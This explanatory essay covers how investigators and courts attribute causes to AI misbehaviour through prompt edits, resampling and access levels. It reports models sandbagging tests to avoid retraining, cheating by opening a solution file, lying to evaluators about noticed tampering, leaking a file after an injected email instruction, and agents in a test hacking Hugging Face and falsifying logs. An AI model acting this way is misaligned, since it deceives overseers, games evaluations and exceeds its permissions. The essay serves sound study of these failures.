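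A claimant who blamed the ethical content alone would therefore lose, while one who blamed the whole combination would win easily. The second claimant would need a legal reason to treat the factors as one cause, perhaps that the same defendant was responsible for all of them. If a different person was responsible for each factor, the court couldn't use the 95% to choose between them.

Both figures also depend on the assumptions that the disclosure in court came from the same model under the same conditions as the test runs, and that the edit removed only the suspected cause.

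The formula counts only the net change, as it did for the courier's district. If the model would otherwise have stayed silent in all of the 35% of runs that still led to disclosure, then removing the content prevented every original disclosure. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from 46% to 100%. More test runs wouldn't narrow that range, because they measure only the two rates.

The same reasoning gives a range of 95% to 100% for the combination. So the 95% is reliable on this point, whereas the 46% means only that the claimant has failed to prove the case. It isn't evidence that the ethical content probably wasn't the cause.

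Both figures are also subject to chance. If each rate came from 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval would be 27% to 60% for the 46% figure and 86% to 98% for the 95% figure. It would take about 1,700 runs of each version to bring the upper end of the first interval below 50%. An expert who can run the model has little excuse for stopping at 100 runs when the result is this close to the threshold.

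The result for the company's country raises a different problem, because it depends on which other factors are present. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden cut the original rate from 65% to 59%, and the formula gives 9%. After the researchers had removed the ethical and legal triggers and a sentence about misleading investors, the same change cut the rate from 19% to 3%, and the formula gives 84%. A court would want the 9%, since the other factors were present in the actual event. An engineer trying to prevent the next disclosure should look at the 84%, because the country starts to matter once the other factors are removed.

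### When an edit changes more than one thing

Changing one field on a loan application is easy, but a sentence in a prompt can affect how a model interprets the rest of the prompt. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and give examples from their own work.

In one experiment, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number from unreliable hints. It could cheat by opening the file that contained the number, and did so in 76.8% of runs. To find out whether it cheated because it was taking a serious test, the researchers reran the task as a casual guessing game, and cheating fell to 56.5%. But the model's reasoning showed that the casual wording had also made it treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The 20-point drop may therefore understate how much the serious test contributed to the cheating.

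An edit can also fail to change the thing it targets. DeepSeek R1 read in a file that models scoring above 50% on an arithmetic test would not be deployed and would be trained to lose the skill. In 60.5% of runs, it gave wrong answers on purpose. Its reasoning suggested that it might have mistaken the file for an instruction to do badly. The researchers added a sentence to explain that they wanted to measure its maximum ability, which should have removed any confusion, but the model still gave wrong answers on purpose in 34.9% of runs. In many runs, it mentioned the new sentence and then gave reasons to disregard it.

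They address this problem by reading the reasoning before and after each edit, making several dissimilar edits to the same factor, and checking whether other methods agree. For R1, they made the file longer and marked the threat as a note for developers, and in a separate edit they moved the threat into a list of past changes. With these edits combined, deliberate failure fell to 4.2%. Matched controls would also help.

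These precautions are sensible, but the first poses a problem for anyone who accepts only interventions as evidence. To find out what an edit changed, the researchers read the model's reasoning, which is an untested explanation. The intervention is still the stronger evidence, but the researchers also needed counterfactual-free evidence to interpret it.

### Whether some edit will always work

One critic of the study objected more broadly that an investigator who makes enough attempts can nearly always find some combination of edits that makes a misbehaviour disappear, and can then claim that the model was merely confused.

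The researchers replied that they had restricted their search to edits that targeted confusion about what the user wanted, and had ruled out edits such as telling the model not to fail on purpose. They had also developed the edits on R1 and then applied them without further tuning to OpenAI's o3, where the rate of deliberate failure fell from 31.6% to zero.

This is a good answer to the charge of searching, but it doesn't show that o3 was confused. The critic pointed to other experiments in which o3's behaviour looked more like an attempt to get deployed. The researchers accepted that their o3 result could mislead readers, and said they had never meant it as a rigorous investigation.

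Hiding the threat doesn't separate the two explanations, because a confused model would no longer see an apparent instruction to fail, and a model trying to get deployed would no longer see a reason to. An investigator could separate them by keeping the confusing wording and changing only what happens to high scorers. A model following what it takes to be an instruction should then fail about as often as before, while the failure rate of a model trying to get deployed should change. The researchers agreed that experiments of this type would be worth trying on R1.

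In a lawsuit, each side could list its edits and predictions before anyone runs them, much as opposing experts could agree on a baseline.

### Replay and resampling

The bank's model returns 11% every time an engineer enters the courier's application with an average postcode. A language model's answers vary between runs, so an engineer can rerun it in two ways. A replay tries to reproduce the original output exactly by restoring the saved inputs, model version, settings and random seed, which is the number the software uses to generate all its "random" choices. Resampling lets the random choices vary over many runs and counts how often the behaviour occurs.

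A successful replay confirms that the investigator has the right model and inputs. An earlier example shows why rerunning the system with an edited prompt and the same seed doesn't establish what would have happened with that prompt.

An instruction in an email raised an AI agent's chance of leaking a private file from 12% to 20%. For cases where the agent received the instruction and leaked the file, holding the random draws fixed gave a 40% probability that it would not have done so without the instruction. That figure assumed only two possible outcomes.

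This version adds a third option, asking the user, which the software lists first. The software draws a number between 0 and 1, and the agent takes the action that the table assigns to that number. The edited prompt leaves out the instruction.

| | Ask the user | Send the file | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0 to 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.30 to 1 |
| Edited prompt | 0 to 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.42 | 0.42 to 1 |

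The agent has a 20% chance of sending the file before the edit and a 12% chance after it. But no random draw leads to a leak both before and after the edit, so the edit appears to prevent every leak. If the software listed "send the file" first, the edit would appear to prevent 40% of leaks. The order of the options has nothing to do with why the agent leaked the file. In a longer output, once a single word differs, the remaining draws also apply to a different text. A replay with an edited prompt is therefore just one more sample, and an expert should report the leak rates from resampling.

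Resampling can also mislead, because a rate across many runs may describe the original run badly. Kimi K2.5 cheated at the number game in only 6 of 99 runs. Singh and colleagues took one of those six, kept the first paragraph of its reasoning and had the model continue from there 29 times. It cheated in 25 of them. By the end of that first paragraph, the run was already very likely to end in cheating, and an investigator who knew only the 6% rate would have missed this.

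An investigator who has the original transcript should resample from several points within it as well as from the beginning. The researchers used a version of this method on R1 in another experiment. R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted tampering with a test, and in 46.9% of runs it then told the evaluators that it had noticed nothing suspicious. When the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead, the rate was 7.4%. To test whether R1's reasoning about the note's author contributed, the researchers discarded each sentence on that subject as it appeared and had the model write another. The rate fell to 33.0%, so those sentences caused some of the false answers, but not most of them.

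### What owners, deployers and outsiders can test

All of this assumes the investigator can still run the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) argues that what an investigation can conclude depends first on what the investigator can access. In its invented example, a financial advice firm uses another company's AI assistant, which starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction.

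| | Evidence within reach | Possible tests | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner (the company that made the model) | Weights, training data and logs | Rerun the same version, edit its internal activity, compare it with an earlier version | Outsiders can't easily reproduce the results |
| Deployer (the advice firm) | Prompts, logs, stored documents, records of the agent's actions | Replay inputs through the parts it controls, change or remove documents | No access to the weights, and the documents keep changing |
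| Outsider (a regulator) | Inputs, outputs and timing | Send new prompts, or study a substitute model | The owner may have changed the model |

In the example, the owner traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with a training-data attribution method, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate this finding as high confidence. The deployer tests one of its stored documents and finds that it doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, but they rate this finding as only medium confidence. The ratings depend more on access than on testing. They warn elsewhere that attribution in large models can indicate a cause but doesn't automatically prove it. The owner could get much better evidence by retraining the model without the suspect examples and checking whether it still recommends the fraudulent product, though that might be expensive.

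Outsiders have a more basic problem. They may be testing a different version of the model from the one involved in the incident, because companies update and retire models without telling everyone who uses them. In the example, the regulator learns that the owner has already changed the model. If the regulator edits a prompt and the bad advice stops, the edit may have removed the cause, or the new version may behave better anyway. Running the original prompt first partly guards against this mistake, but if the new version no longer gives the bad advice, testing it can't show why the old one did.

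As a remedy, Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that links an output to the exact model version, configuration, stored documents and other conditions that produced it. No standard way of doing this exists yet, so an outsider who tests a model through its public interface usually has to take the company's word that it is the same version that produced the output.

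#### What disappears first

Their paper also ranks the evidence by how quickly it disappears. Activity in the processor's memory may last less than one request. The full text the model received, including any documents the software looked up for it, is usually lost when the request ends unless somebody logs it. Stored documents and an agent's notes last longer but keep changing. The weights and training data last longest, but usually only the owner has them.

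Attribution inside a language model, like a rerun, depends on the records kept from the incident. Scoring internal components requires the model's activations, which probably weren't saved. An investigator can usually recompute them from the weights and the full text, so those are the things to preserve, along with the settings and the results of any tools the agent used.

The EU's AI Act will help somewhat once its postponed rules for high-risk systems apply. Article 12 requires such systems to record events automatically, and Article 19 covers keeping the logs. But the Act doesn't define a way to prove which version of a model produced an output.

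### The motives of OpenAI's agents

Investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had far more evidence than most outsiders get, but they could not rerun the main model. In August, OpenAI published a 37-page account of the incident, and a 91-page independent analysis appeared the same day (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt wrote the independent analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

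They concluded that the agents, which were taking a cybersecurity test, seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The Decoder's earlier article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had described their goal as stealing the solutions.

Part of the evidence for the new finding is what the agents wrote in their reasoning. The investigators had AI models label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Information about the scorer appeared as a reason in 97 transcripts, and solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. When a model picked one primary motive per agent, it chose information about the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' attempts for 30%. Wijk and colleagues note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the labels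 carefully. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their analysis, and about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model.

These counts warrant caution. Kimi's most frequently stated reasons for whistleblowing were not the ones whose removal mattered most, and the same could be true here. The 100 agents' accounts were also not independent, because the agents had been reading one another's messages on a shared board. Some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases the investigators found were small tests. The agents showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, which is the part that matters for motive.

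The agents' circumstances are more persuasive evidence for the finding than the counts. Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the required way. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Details of the scorer would therefore have been much more useful to them than stolen answers. This makes the finding likely to be right, although it is inferred from records and has not been tested.

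The investigators had little opportunity to rerun the system. OpenAI had withdrawn the model behind about 95% of the agents, and even its own researchers could not use it. The agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour and the counterfactual question of whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reported that METR had earlier called for outside investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report complained that the team apparently couldn't do any ablation experiments.

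OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge in a footnote that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions.

The missing experiment would run two sets of agents in a sealed copy of the test. One set would learn from its instructions that the scorer checks only the final answer. The other would receive the official solutions but no information about the scorer. If worry about the scorer drove the attack, attempts to break out should become rare in the first set and continue in the second. GPT-5.6 Sol was available for such a test, though its behaviour might differ from the main model's.

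A fair rerun would be expensive. The agents influenced one another, so it would have to restart a whole group, and a group of a thousand agents counts as one run. But the main model may well still exist. In a statement that readers quoted in the same comments, OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model, and didn't mention deleting it.
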